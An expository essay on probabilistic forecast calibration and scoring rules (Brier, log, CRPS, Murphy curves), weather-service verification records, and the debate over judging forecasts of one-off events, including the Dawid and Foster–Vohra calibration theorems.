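# Frequency calibration as a standard for judging forecasts of one-off events

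## What calibration is, and the objection to it

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, its 70% forecasts are well calibrated. Evaluators usually check each stated probability separately, testing whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for 90%. Meteorologists pioneered this check, often calling it reliability, and people now apply it to medical risks, economic forecasts, political predictions and the outputs of machine-learning systems.

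Someone who predicts rain is wrong if the day is dry. Foster and Vohra open *Calibration* by asking whether a forecaster who gave rain a 25% chance was wrong if it rained. The question can't be answered from that day alone, because a 25% forecast allows for rain. Calibration instead tests a group of forecasts together. An invented record of 100 forecasts, sorted by stated probability, illustrates this.

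| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 3 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 9 | 45% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| All | 100 | 42 | 42 | 42% |

The forecaster was exactly right about how many events would happen in the 10%, 70% and 90% groups and was off by one in each of the others. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), a paper on financial risk models, describes the usual way to display such a record, which is to plot the share of events that happened against the stated probability and see how close the points lie to the diagonal. Forecasters call this plot a reliability diagram.

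A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. A rival who said 42% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on these 100 cases but would not have shown which were likelier. The rival's forecasts lack resolution, the degree to which different probabilities separate cases with different outcome rates. For this reason, *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration over a whole record as a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong, but a poor forecaster may still pass.

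### Tally, limit and assumed distribution

Writers use "calibration" to mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about one-off events depends on which one a writer means.

A tally needs nothing beyond a finished record. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the forecasts and y₁, …, yₙ for the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Finite calibration holds over that set when

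p₁ + … + pₙ = y₁ + … + yₙ.

The record in the table satisfies the equation over all 100 forecasts, with 42 on each side, but not within the 30% group or the 50% group. So whether the forecasts count as calibrated depends on which ones we add up. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) does not require the forecasts in a set to share the same value. The tally also covers only the recorded forecasts, so we can conclude something about the 101st only by assuming that it resembles the first 100 in some relevant way.

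Other definitions use an infinite record. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid imagines a "conceptually infinite" sequence of weather forecasts, picks out the days on which the stated probability was close to some chosen value, and asks on what proportion of those days it rained in the long run. That proportion is a long-run frequency, the value that the share of occurrences settles on as trials continue without end. The share may never settle. If one wet day is followed by two dry days, then four wet, then eight dry, with each spell twice as long as the last, the share of wet days keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Even when the share does settle, no finite record can prove or refute a claim about the limit, because no finite opening stretch of days affects an infinite average.

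Computer scientists and statisticians often define calibration inside a model of the world instead. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, assume a probability distribution from which nature draws both cases and outcomes. Their predictor has perfect calibration if, for every value v that it gives out, the expected outcome among the cases with that value is v:

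E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

The expectation is taken under the assumed distribution, which nobody observes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a similar set-up, in which the true distribution "remains hypothetical". A predictor can have the property exactly and still give probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies. If each of the 20 events in the table's 30% group really had an independent 30% chance, exactly six would happen less than one time in five, and a count between four and eight would occur about 78% of the time. The table's count of seven is therefore almost no evidence against the forecaster.

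### What the number refers to

An older disagreement about probability itself underlies these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) opens with the question of what ordinary claims about probability mean, such as that there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or that a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of similar cases in which the event happens. *What are we weighting for?* (Peters, Adamou and colleagues, 2020) recounts that, before computer models, forecasters compared the day's wind and pressure with old records and looked up what weather had followed. Frequencies like these can be observed, but only over a finite number of cases. The frequency over infinitely many cases is a parameter in a model, and a finite record can be a bad guide to it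 when the event is rare. If an event happens in 0.1% of cases in the long run, about 99.5% of records with 100 observations will contain it once or not at all. An observer who relies on one of these records will estimate the probability as either zero or 1%, which is ten times the true figure.

Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar, and the group they choose is called the reference class. In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how probable it was that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty survive at one rate and consumptives at another, and Smith belongs to both groups and many more. Narrowing the class until it fits him perfectly leaves a class of one, whose only possible frequencies are 0 and 1. Höltgen adds that agreeing on the class may not settle the number, since two mortality tables can give different rates for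 it. This is called the reference class problem, and it is most serious for one-off events, such as a particular election, which nobody can repeat under the same conditions.

On the belief reading, a probability measures how strongly a person expects the event, and bets make the measure precise. Someone whose probability for rain is 0.7 regards 70p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The rules of probability follow from refusing any set of bets that is certain to lose money. A person who put rain at 0.7 and no rain at 0.4 would pay £1.10 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one pays £1, losing 10p whether or not it rained. Statisticians call beliefs that avoid such losses coherent. Dawid understands weather forecasts in this way, and usually prefers to see a forecast as an estimate of the outcome itself, 1 or 0, rather than of some "true" chance of rain. The definition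 doesn't use a reference class, though a sensible person may well consult one.

On the model-based reading, a probability is the output of a procedure. A modern weather service runs many simulations of tomorrow, and a 70% chance of rain often means that it rains in 70% of them, though Peters and colleagues remark that the link between such a statement and physical reality is not completely clear. Höltgen extends the reading to every probability: someone selects features of a situation and applies a rule that converts them into a number. Even casino odds depend on these choices. The usual rule for a roulette wheel uses only its symmetry, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcomes better, and it worked in real casinos. Two models can therefore give different probabilities for the same event even if neither gets a fact about it wrong, and calibration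 is one basis for choosing between them.

### The Brier and log scores

A scoring rule marks each forecast against its outcome, and the average of the marks gives a single figure for the forecaster.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The record in the table scores 0.174, while the rival who always said 42% scores 0.244 despite being better calibrated, because the score adds calibration error to a measure of how mixed the outcomes are within each group. These two parts are 0.001 and 0.173 for the table, and 0 and 0.244 for the rival.

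The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. The 70% forecast scores about −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log and Brier scores differ most over extreme forecasts. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a long record of good forecasts can make up for it. The log score for the same mistake is minus infinity, so no number of good forecasts can make up for it.

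Both are proper scoring rules: under them forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes q and states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, it would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

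The proof does not require repeated events, because the expectation is calculated from the forecaster's own belief about a single event. Forecasters therefore have a reason to be honest even about an election or a war, but one score gives others little reason to trust them because it can't distinguish skill from luck.

### The objection

Critics hold that calibration presumes a kind of repetition which many important forecasts lack. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

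1. Calibration compares forecasts with frequencies.
2. The comparison has meaning only if a long-run frequency exists.
3. Weather, climate and future bank balances have no long-run frequency.
4. Such forecasts therefore need another standard, and the standard should be how well they serve decisions.

Premise 3 groups together cases that differ. Gneiting and colleagues define one form of calibration using limits whose existence, in meteorology, corresponds to a stable climate, and they call this a natural assumption. Assuming a stable climate may do little harm when forecasting rain over the next few years, but that assumption is in doubt when forecasting temperatures after a century of warming. A household's savings are another different case, because they follow a single path only once.

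Some supporters of premise 4 do not rely on the steps before it. Judd (2015), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, starts from model error. A forecaster estimates the share of red balls in an urn and takes bets at the matching odds. A customer who knows the true share will almost surely bankrupt that forecaster eventually. Judd proposes that forecasters issue odds that add up to more than one, with the smallest excess that keeps them solvent. Users could take the excess as a measure of how far the forecaster trusts the model. The urn has a long-run frequency, so this objection would stand even if premise 3 were false.

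Taleb (2019) writes in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that calibration "mistracks real life outcomes outside narrow binary bets". His example is a trader who thinks the market is more likely to rise than to fall but bets on a fall. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% drop. The average result is a loss of 2.3%, and a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated about the market's direction could fail to foresee that loss.

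Defenders of the finite tally think that premises 1 and 2 use "frequency" in two senses. If the word means the share of events in a finished record, premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false, because that share exists as soon as the record does. If it means a limit, premise 1 is false of a tally, which compares a finite sum of forecasts with a finite count of events. Höltgen concedes that definitions by infinite sequences all but presuppose objective frequencies, and drops those definitions but keeps calibration. Critics reply that people want the tally as a guide to the next forecast, and that a record with nothing stable behind it offers no guidance.

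Dawid keeps the infinite sequence but rejects premise 2. He writes that calibration "does not require a background of repeated trials under constant conditions". The days that received a forecast of 70% may have nothing else in common. In the example of the lengthening wet and dry spells, the overall share of wet days never settles, but a forecaster who had spotted the pattern could say 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, and would always be perfectly calibrated. Dawid also proves that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome as they go must expect to be well calibrated, whatever the events.

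Premise 3 can be challenged on factual grounds, separately for each subject. A defender has to show that the relevant rates stay steady for as long as the forecasts matter, or that someone can sort the cases into groups with steady rates.

Against premise 4, the usual reply is that calibration and usefulness for decisions do not compete. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and going without one in the rain costs 0.9, so a person who knew the true chances would carry it whenever the chance of rain was at least 10%. A person who has only an imperfect but calibrated forecast, and nothing else to go on, can do no better than apply the same 10% rule to the stated figures. Money gives a second link, through Kelly betting, which means staking the share of one's money that maximises its expected logarithm. Judd shows that a bettor who divides everything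 among the outcomes in proportions pᵢ, at odds qᵢ, gains at an average rate of

Σ πᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the πᵢ are the true probabilities, and that the rate is highest when each pᵢ equals πᵢ. If the odds are themselves probabilities, this rate is the bettor's expected log score minus the bookmaker's. In that game a ranking by profit is a ranking by a proper scoring rule. Taleb's trader faces a different problem, because the loss depends on how far the market falls. A forecast of the whole range of possible falls would speak to it, and Gneiting and colleagues have worked out calibration checks for forecasts of that kind.

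The seven cases below run roughly from much repetition to none. The first is daily rain forecasts, and the second is a mathematical game in which a forecaster who knows nothing can play any number of rounds. The third is a hospital that sees thousands of patients, though each patient's illness runs its course only once. The fourth covers inflation figures, which keep arriving while the economy changes, and a household's future balance, of which there is only one. The fifth is American presidential elections, which come every four years. The last two are this century's climate, which will happen once, and human extinction, which can happen at most once.

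## Daily rain forecasts

No two days have the same atmosphere, so whether it rains in Denver tomorrow is as much a one-off event as an election result. Rain is still the standard example of calibration because forecasters answer the same question every day and use very few probabilities. Someone who works in steps of ten percentage points has eleven possible figures and will use most of them many times a year. A calibration check groups days by their forecast, so it counts a July day with scattered thunderstorms together with a November day with a front approaching if both had a 30% forecast.

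The US Weather Bureau introduced rain probabilities in June 1965. According to Ruth and Huntemann (2017), the original proposal assumed that the science was good enough to predict such probabilities, that forecasters could do so reliably, and that the public would understand them after a little instruction. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) supported the second assumption with results from American forecasting programmes.

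### What the records show

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected 1.4 million forecasts that the US National Weather Service published for 734 places between November 2008 and October 2010. Each forecast gave the chance of measurable rain or snow during a twelve-hour period one to three days ahead. The skill column below shows how much the forecasts' Brier score improves on that of a forecaster who always states the average frequency. Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for no improvement.

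| Season and lead time | Forecasts | Average forecast | Periods that were wet | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day | 222,717 | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.090 | 0.469 |
| October–March, 3 days | 217,743 | 16.8% | 21.8% | 0.114 | 0.329 |
| April–September, 1 day | 248,348 | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.110 | 0.358 |
| April–September, 3 days | 247,564 | 15.8% | 21.9% | 0.133 | 0.223 |

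The forecasts in the first row add up to about 44,800 wet periods, and about 48,600 occurred. The three-day summer forecasts did worse, adding up to about 39,100 when about 54,200 occurred. Some of this shortfall may have arisen because the service's website left out forecasts of 0% and usually those of 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

They also tested each stated value separately, and most values failed. The test was strict. It allowed a stated probability f, used N times, to differ from the observed frequency by at most

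2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N),

a margin that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would exceed only 1% of the time. With 10,000 forecasts of 30%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a service would fail if it rained on 32% of those occasions. The formula also treats the forecasts as independent, although one storm can soak dozens of stations on the same afternoon. Bickel and colleagues point out that allowing for this would widen the margin. The service was not perfectly calibrated, but one day ahead its average forecast was within about three points of the truth.

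A private forecaster's record shows why grouping forecasts by the stated probability alone may not be enough. In *TWC Northeast*, *TWC East North Central* and *TWC West*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) list how often it rained after each probability given by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. They pool forecasts made one to nine days ahead.

| Stated probability | Northeast | Upper Midwest | California and Nevada |
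|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| 60% | 44% | 39% | 46% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% | 86% |
| 100% | 91% | 77% | 97% |

In all three regions, it rained less often after a 60% forecast than after a 40% forecast. Lead time explains much of this. In the Northeast, it rained 65% of the time after a 60% forecast made six days ahead, but only 35% of the time after one made nine days ahead. The company's staff adjusted the forecasts for the first six days and left those for the seventh to ninth to a computer, so the chance of rain after a 60% forecast was quite different depending on which had produced it. A viewer who knew the lead time could have distinguished the two kinds of forecast, and would have had good reason to check them separately.

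### Predicting how well a plan will turn out

We can tell from a calibrated record how many of a set of days were wet. Höltgen argues that this count is what makes probabilities useful, and proves a result connecting the count to decisions. The result uses utilities, numbers for how much a person values each outcome.

As before, pᵢ is the forecast for day i and yᵢ is its outcome. Let uᵢ(1) be the person's utility on that day if it rains and uᵢ(0) their utility if it stays dry. Now collect all the days on which rain would bring the same utility. The forecasts for those days must add up to the number of them that are wet. The same must hold for every set of days on which dry weather would bring the same utility. If both conditions are met, then

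Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)].

The left side is the total utility the person receives, and the right side is the total they can calculate beforehand from the forecasts. We prove the result by grouping the terms of the left-hand sum by utility value. Each value is then multiplied by the number of days on which the person receives it, and the conditions let us replace that number with a sum of forecasts.

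Höltgen's example is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 0 on a wet day and −1 on a dry one, while going without has a utility of −3 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the expected utility is p − 1 with the umbrella and −3p without it, so the person should carry it when p is above 25%. Here are ten invented days under that policy.

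| Day | Forecast | Umbrella | Weather | Expected utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | Dry | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | Yes | Wet | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | No | Dry | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | Wet | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | No | Wet | −0.6 | −3 |
| 6 | 10% | No | Dry | −0.3 | 0 |
| 7 | 50% | Yes | Dry | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | 20% | No | Dry | −0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | Yes | Wet | −0.1 | 0 |
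| 10 | 20% | No | Dry | −0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 wet days | 4 days | 4 wet days | −4.0 | −4 |

The forecasts for the six days without an umbrella add up to 1, and one of those days was wet. The forecasts for the other four add up to 3, and three were wet. The person could therefore have known on the first morning that the ten days would bring a total of −4, though not which days would go badly. The calculation doesn't depend on any later days or on a long-run frequency of rain. Nor do the forecasts have to match the frequency of rain at each stated value. They didn't here, because it rained on both of the 90% days and on one of the four 20% days.

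The forecasts have to add up to the right number of wet days within each of the two groups that the policy creates, the days with an umbrella and the days without, and not only over all the days together. If the rain on day 5 had fallen on day 7 instead, the forecasts would still have added up to the right number of wet days, four, but the person would have had an umbrella on every wet day and no other, for an actual total of 0 instead of the expected −4. A different policy creates different groups. With the rain as it actually fell, carrying the umbrella only when the forecast was above 60% would have brought −3 instead of the expected −5, beating the policy that looked best. The forecasts for the seven days without an umbrella would have added up to 1.5 when only one was wet, and those for the other three days to 2.5 when all were wet.

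Calibration at each stated value removes this problem for rules of the form "carry the umbrella above a certain percentage". Every such rule splits the days into two groups by their stated value. Forecasts that are right for each value are therefore right for both groups, and the 25% rule brings the highest total of any such rule. Höltgen calls this a fairly benign assumption for rain. It is harder to satisfy when the stakes vary. If umbrellas work badly in wind, the forecasts must be right for windy and calm days separately. Ten days allow 1,024 combinations of carrying and not carrying, and Höltgen notes that comparing them all this way would require perfect forecasts, with 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one.

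Höltgen shows that the error is limited if people group days with roughly equal utilities instead of exactly equal ones. If the utilities within each group differ by at most δ, and the forecasts add up correctly within the groups, the predicted total for d days is wrong by at most δ × d. For example, if utilities are grouped to the nearest tenth, the ten-day total could be off by up to 1.

Höltgen uses a theorem about sampling to explain why the condition should hold for days that haven't happened yet. If d forecasts are drawn at random from a large population, the share of possible samples whose average error exceeds the population's by ε or more is below exp(−dε²/2). The same limit applies to samples whose average error is lower than the population's by ε or more. If the forecasts in the whole population are 20 points too high on average, at most about 10.5% of samples of 200 will have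 an average error under 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. A long record of good calibration is therefore unlikely to come from a badly calibrated population.

Next year's forecasts are not a random draw from any such population, and Höltgen accepts that the theorem helps only where there is reason to think the sample unbiased. This assumption is still weaker than the one critics attribute to calibration, because it allows rain to become more or less frequent as long as the forecaster's errors stay much the same. But those errors may change. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked The Weather Channel's forecasts at 42 places over 14 months and found that they overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. In the later data from 734 places, the April–September forecasts averaged 20.8% and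 it rained 21.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different places, but correcting the later forecasts for the earlier bias would probably have made them worse.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Someone who always states the average frequency of rain also meets Höltgen's condition for every threshold rule. Foster and Hart (2023) show in *Calibeating* that such forecasts can still be of little use. In their example, it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. A third forecaster says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. This forecaster is badly calibrated, since it always rains after a forecast of 75% and never after one of 25%, but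 has a Brier score of 0.0625 and is plainly more useful than the one who says 50%.

The Brier score can tell these forecasters apart because it counts mixed outcomes within a group as well as calibration error. Sort n forecasts into groups by stated value. Group k contains nₖ forecasts of fₖ, and the event happens in a share oₖ of them. Within that group, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome is

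(fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The first term is the calibration error, and the second is zero if the group's outcomes are all the same. Averaged over the groups, the second term equals o(1 − o), where o is the overall share of events, minus the variance of the group shares. So the full score is

Brier = (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

Meteorologists call these three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Reliability" is an awkward name because a large reliability term means poor calibration. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so a forecaster can improve the score only by lowering the reliability term or raising the resolution term.

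| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster's mistake is easy to repair afterwards, because replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0% removes the calibration error and leaves the resolution unchanged. No relabelling can help the forecaster who always says 50%, because those forecasts are the same on wet days and dry ones. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by a calibration test alone, particularly since a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee passing the calibration test, as the next section explains. Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that the same three-part split exists for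 every strictly proper score, meaning one where forecasters expect their best result only if they report what they believe, so the argument doesn't depend on squaring the errors.

In the National Weather Service's record, resolution was about ten times as large as the reliability term. Resolution fell as the forecasts looked further ahead, while reliability hardly changed. Bickel and colleagues expected this, because a forecaster who knows less about later days can stay calibrated by keeping closer to the average. The Weather Channel's nine-day forecasts did not keep closer to the average. From October to March, their average forecast was 23.2%, close to the 21.6% of the time that it rained. But their skill was −0.080, so viewers would have done better using the average frequency every day.

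Perdomo and Recht, whom Höltgen quotes, conclude for reasons like these that calibration does little more than give forecasters and their audience a shared meaning for the numbers. Höltgen replies that a calibrated forecaster leads people to better decisions than an uncalibrated one who separates the days equally well. Both positions fit the table above, because calibration is worth having once a forecaster has some resolution but adds little without it.

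### Skill that comes from geography

Resolution can also mislead if it comes from differences that everyone already knows about. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond stating each island's usual range of temperatures. The daily maximum temperature varies around +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The forecasts concern whether it will exceed zero. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and drew the forecasts at random from the local climate.

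Any sensible measure should show no skill here, and the usual one shows none if α is zero. But when they pooled the islands, the apparent skill rose with α. At α = 1, the temperature exceeds zero on about 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A constant forecast of 50%, the pooled average, would score 0.25, while forecasts of roughly 84% and 16% score about 0.135. That gives a skill of 0.46, close to the National Weather Service's for winter rain one day ahead. The forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated and have plenty of resolution, but the islanders learn nothing new from them.

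The same thing happens with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras took 25 winters of computer forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of precipitation would fall in a day, for a grid of points across the United States. Because the forecasts were yes-or-no, they used the equitable threat score, which counts correct warnings as a share of all warnings and missed events, after subtracting the correct warnings that chance would produce. Pooling the whole country gave a score of 0.415. When they sorted the points into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results, the score fell to about 0.28. Rainy areas had better forecasts, and they dominated the pooled score because most of the events happened there.

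Hamill and Juras recommend scoring places with similar climates together, or changing the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as rainfall above the local median. Scores for smaller groups are noisier, and a forecaster with a short record may not have enough data to divide. Bickel and colleagues had enough data to score nine regions and two seasons separately. One day ahead in winter, the National Weather Service's skill ranged from 0.282 in the northern Plains and Rockies to 0.516 in the Southeast. The simple average of the nine regional figures is 0.44, against 0.469 for the pooled data, so differences between regions account for little of the service's apparent skill. However, places within a region also differ, and averaging by region doesn't remove the effect of those differences.

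### From scores to costs

Critics who want to judge forecasts by decisions can begin with the simplest kind of user. A roofer has left a roof open overnight. Covering it costs C, and leaving it uncovered costs L if it rains, where L is larger than C. With a chance of rain p, the expected cost of leaving it open is pL, so the roofer should cover it when pL > C, or

p > C/L.

We write t for the ratio C/L. A roofer who can cover the roof for £50 and would otherwise lose £1,000 has a threshold of 5%. Anyone who follows such a rule is a threshold user. The person with the umbrella is also a threshold user, with a threshold of 25%, because getting soaked is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly.

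Now compare this user with someone who knows for certain whether it will rain. If it stays dry, the well-informed person pays nothing, so a user who took protection has wasted C. If it rains, the well-informed person pays C, so a user who took none has lost an extra L − C. Dividing by L gives the excess loss:

- t, if the user protects and it stays dry;
- 1 − t, if the user does not protect and it rains;
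- 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a large number of users receive the same forecast p, and that their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with thresholds below p protect themselves and the rest don't. If it stays dry, only the first group suffers an excess loss, and the average over all users is

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2.

If it rains, only the second group suffers one, and the average is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2.

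In both cases the result is (p − y)²/2, half the Brier score for that forecast. For a forecast of 70%, these users' average loss is 0.045 if it rains and 0.245 if it stays dry. Over a whole record, half the average Brier score equals the average loss that the forecaster's mistakes cause among users whose thresholds are spread evenly. This derivation doesn't use a true probability or a long-run frequency, and it applies to a single day as well as to a thousand.

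That weakens the contrast between scoring forecasts and judging them by decisions, since the standard score already measures the quality of decisions, though only for one particular population, which real users needn't resemble. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, explain that practically every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of losses like these, and that each rule weights the thresholds differently. They double each loss, so that equal weights give the Brier score itself. The log score uses weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which grow without limit as the threshold t approaches 0 or 1. It penalizes a forecast of 0% so severely when the event happens because it gives enormous weight to people who could have protected themselves at almost no cost but, given the forecast, had no reason to.

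Many users take precautions even when the probability of rain is low, because precautions often cost little compared with the damage they prevent. The best forecaster for them may not have the best Brier score. In an invented example, two perfectly calibrated forecasters predict rain for 400 days, divided into four sets of 100.

| Wet days in each 100 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
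| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 70% | 50% |
| 90 | 70% | 90% |

Forecaster B has the better Brier score, 0.130 against 0.145, because separating the 50% days from the 90% days adds more resolution than A's separation of the 0% days from the 20% days. B's distinction doesn't help the roofer with a threshold of 5%, who needs to cover the roof on both kinds of day. With B's forecasts, the roofer would cover it every night, including 240 dry ones, for an excess loss of 240 × 0.05 = 12 in units of L. With A's forecasts, the roofer could leave it open for the 100 days that were certain to be dry, and the excess loss would be 7. A user with a threshold of 60% would prefer B, with an excess loss of 34 against 44 for A.

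Low thresholds also change which calibration errors matter. When The Weather Channel forecast a 0% chance of rain in the Northeast, it rained 11% of the time. A user with a threshold of 50% loses nothing by believing the forecast, because the right decision is the same at 0% and 11%. The roofer, whose threshold is 5%, should have covered the roof. Over 100 such days, the roofer's excess loss would be 11 × 0.95 = 10.45 from trusting the forecast, but only 89 × 0.05 = 4.45 from covering the roof every time.

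Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting a forecaster's average loss at every threshold, which they call a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's throughout, every threshold user is better off with the first, and nobody has to choose the weights. Among solar flare forecasts, they found that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration did better than a Korean service at every threshold. The curves often cross. The Korean service, for example, had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinitely bad log score. To rank forecasters whose curves cross, someone has to decide whose losses count for most, which a calibration test doesn't require. The threshold user is also a simplification, with only one precaution to take or leave and losses that add up. A bettor who can vary the stake needs a different analysis, which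 the section on money gives.

Weather services also forecast how much rain will fall, and they often score these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies the Brier score to the forecast that rainfall will not exceed a given amount, and adds up the results over every possible amount. Developers now train machine-learned weather models directly on the CRPS. In July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running AIFS ENS, a learned ensemble, which is a set of alternative forecasts for the same day. The Centre trained the model to reduce a version of the CRPS that corrects for the limited number of forecasts in the set. Google DeepMind also used the CRPS to train WeatherNext 2, which it released that November. DeepMind had instead trained its earlier model, GenCast, to turn random noise into plausible weather, and evaluated it both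 by the CRPS and by its value to users with different ratios of cost to loss.

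## A forecaster who knows nothing and still passes

A forecaster can be calibrated about rain without knowing anything about the weather. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that someone with only a list of past forecasts and outcomes can be sure of ending up close to calibrated, even if an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. The theorem supports defenders of calibration because it doesn't assume that rain has a long-run frequency, but it also supports critics because it shows that passing the test proves little about what a forecaster knows.

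### Certain of one's own calibration

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome as they go must expect to be calibrated. The result holds for days picked by any rule that uses only information available the evening before, such as every Monday, every day after rain or every day with a forecast near 30%. If the rule never stops picking days, the forecaster must be certain that, on the picked days, the gap between the average forecast and the share that were wet will shrink toward zero as the record grows.

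The proof is short. Let eₖ be the outcome on the kth chosen day, 1 or 0, minus the forecast for it. The forecaster expects eₖ to average zero, because the forecast is their own expectation of the outcome. Now consider the sum

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + …

An outcome of 1 or 0 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum is at most (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A sum of this kind converges with probability 1, and whenever it converges, the plain average of the errors tends to zero. This requires no assumptions about the weather, because the "probability 1" is the forecaster's own.

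Dawid thought this result damaging to the theory of coherence. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall below. To the forecaster, each day's outcome is like the toss of a fair coin, so the chance that at least 80 of the first 100 days turn out hotter is about one in 1.8 billion. If that happened, most people would start adding a few degrees to their forecasts. But a coherent forecaster has already taken the run of hot days into account in each new forecast, and correcting it again would mean holding two different probabilities for the same event. Dawid concluded that sensible forecasters must sometimes be incoherent.

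The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, accepted the theorem and saw nothing wrong with it. Coherence is a mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though they will soon be proved wrong. Kadane also asked what finite run of days should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated.

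In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded that if every coherent forecaster with feedback is sure of being calibrated in the long run, long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Two forecasters who disagree about tomorrow will each expect to pass the long-run test. The argument doesn't apply to finite records, since after a hundred days one of the two may be much better calibrated than the other.

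### Weather that defeats any fixed method

A forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong. Suppose an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points.

Dawid discusses a method that forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n. Against this opponent, the forecasts begin 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, and it rains every second day. Over 100 days the forecasts add up to 49.0, close to the actual 50 wet days. But the forecaster fails if we check the days with forecasts below 50% separately, because all of them were wet.

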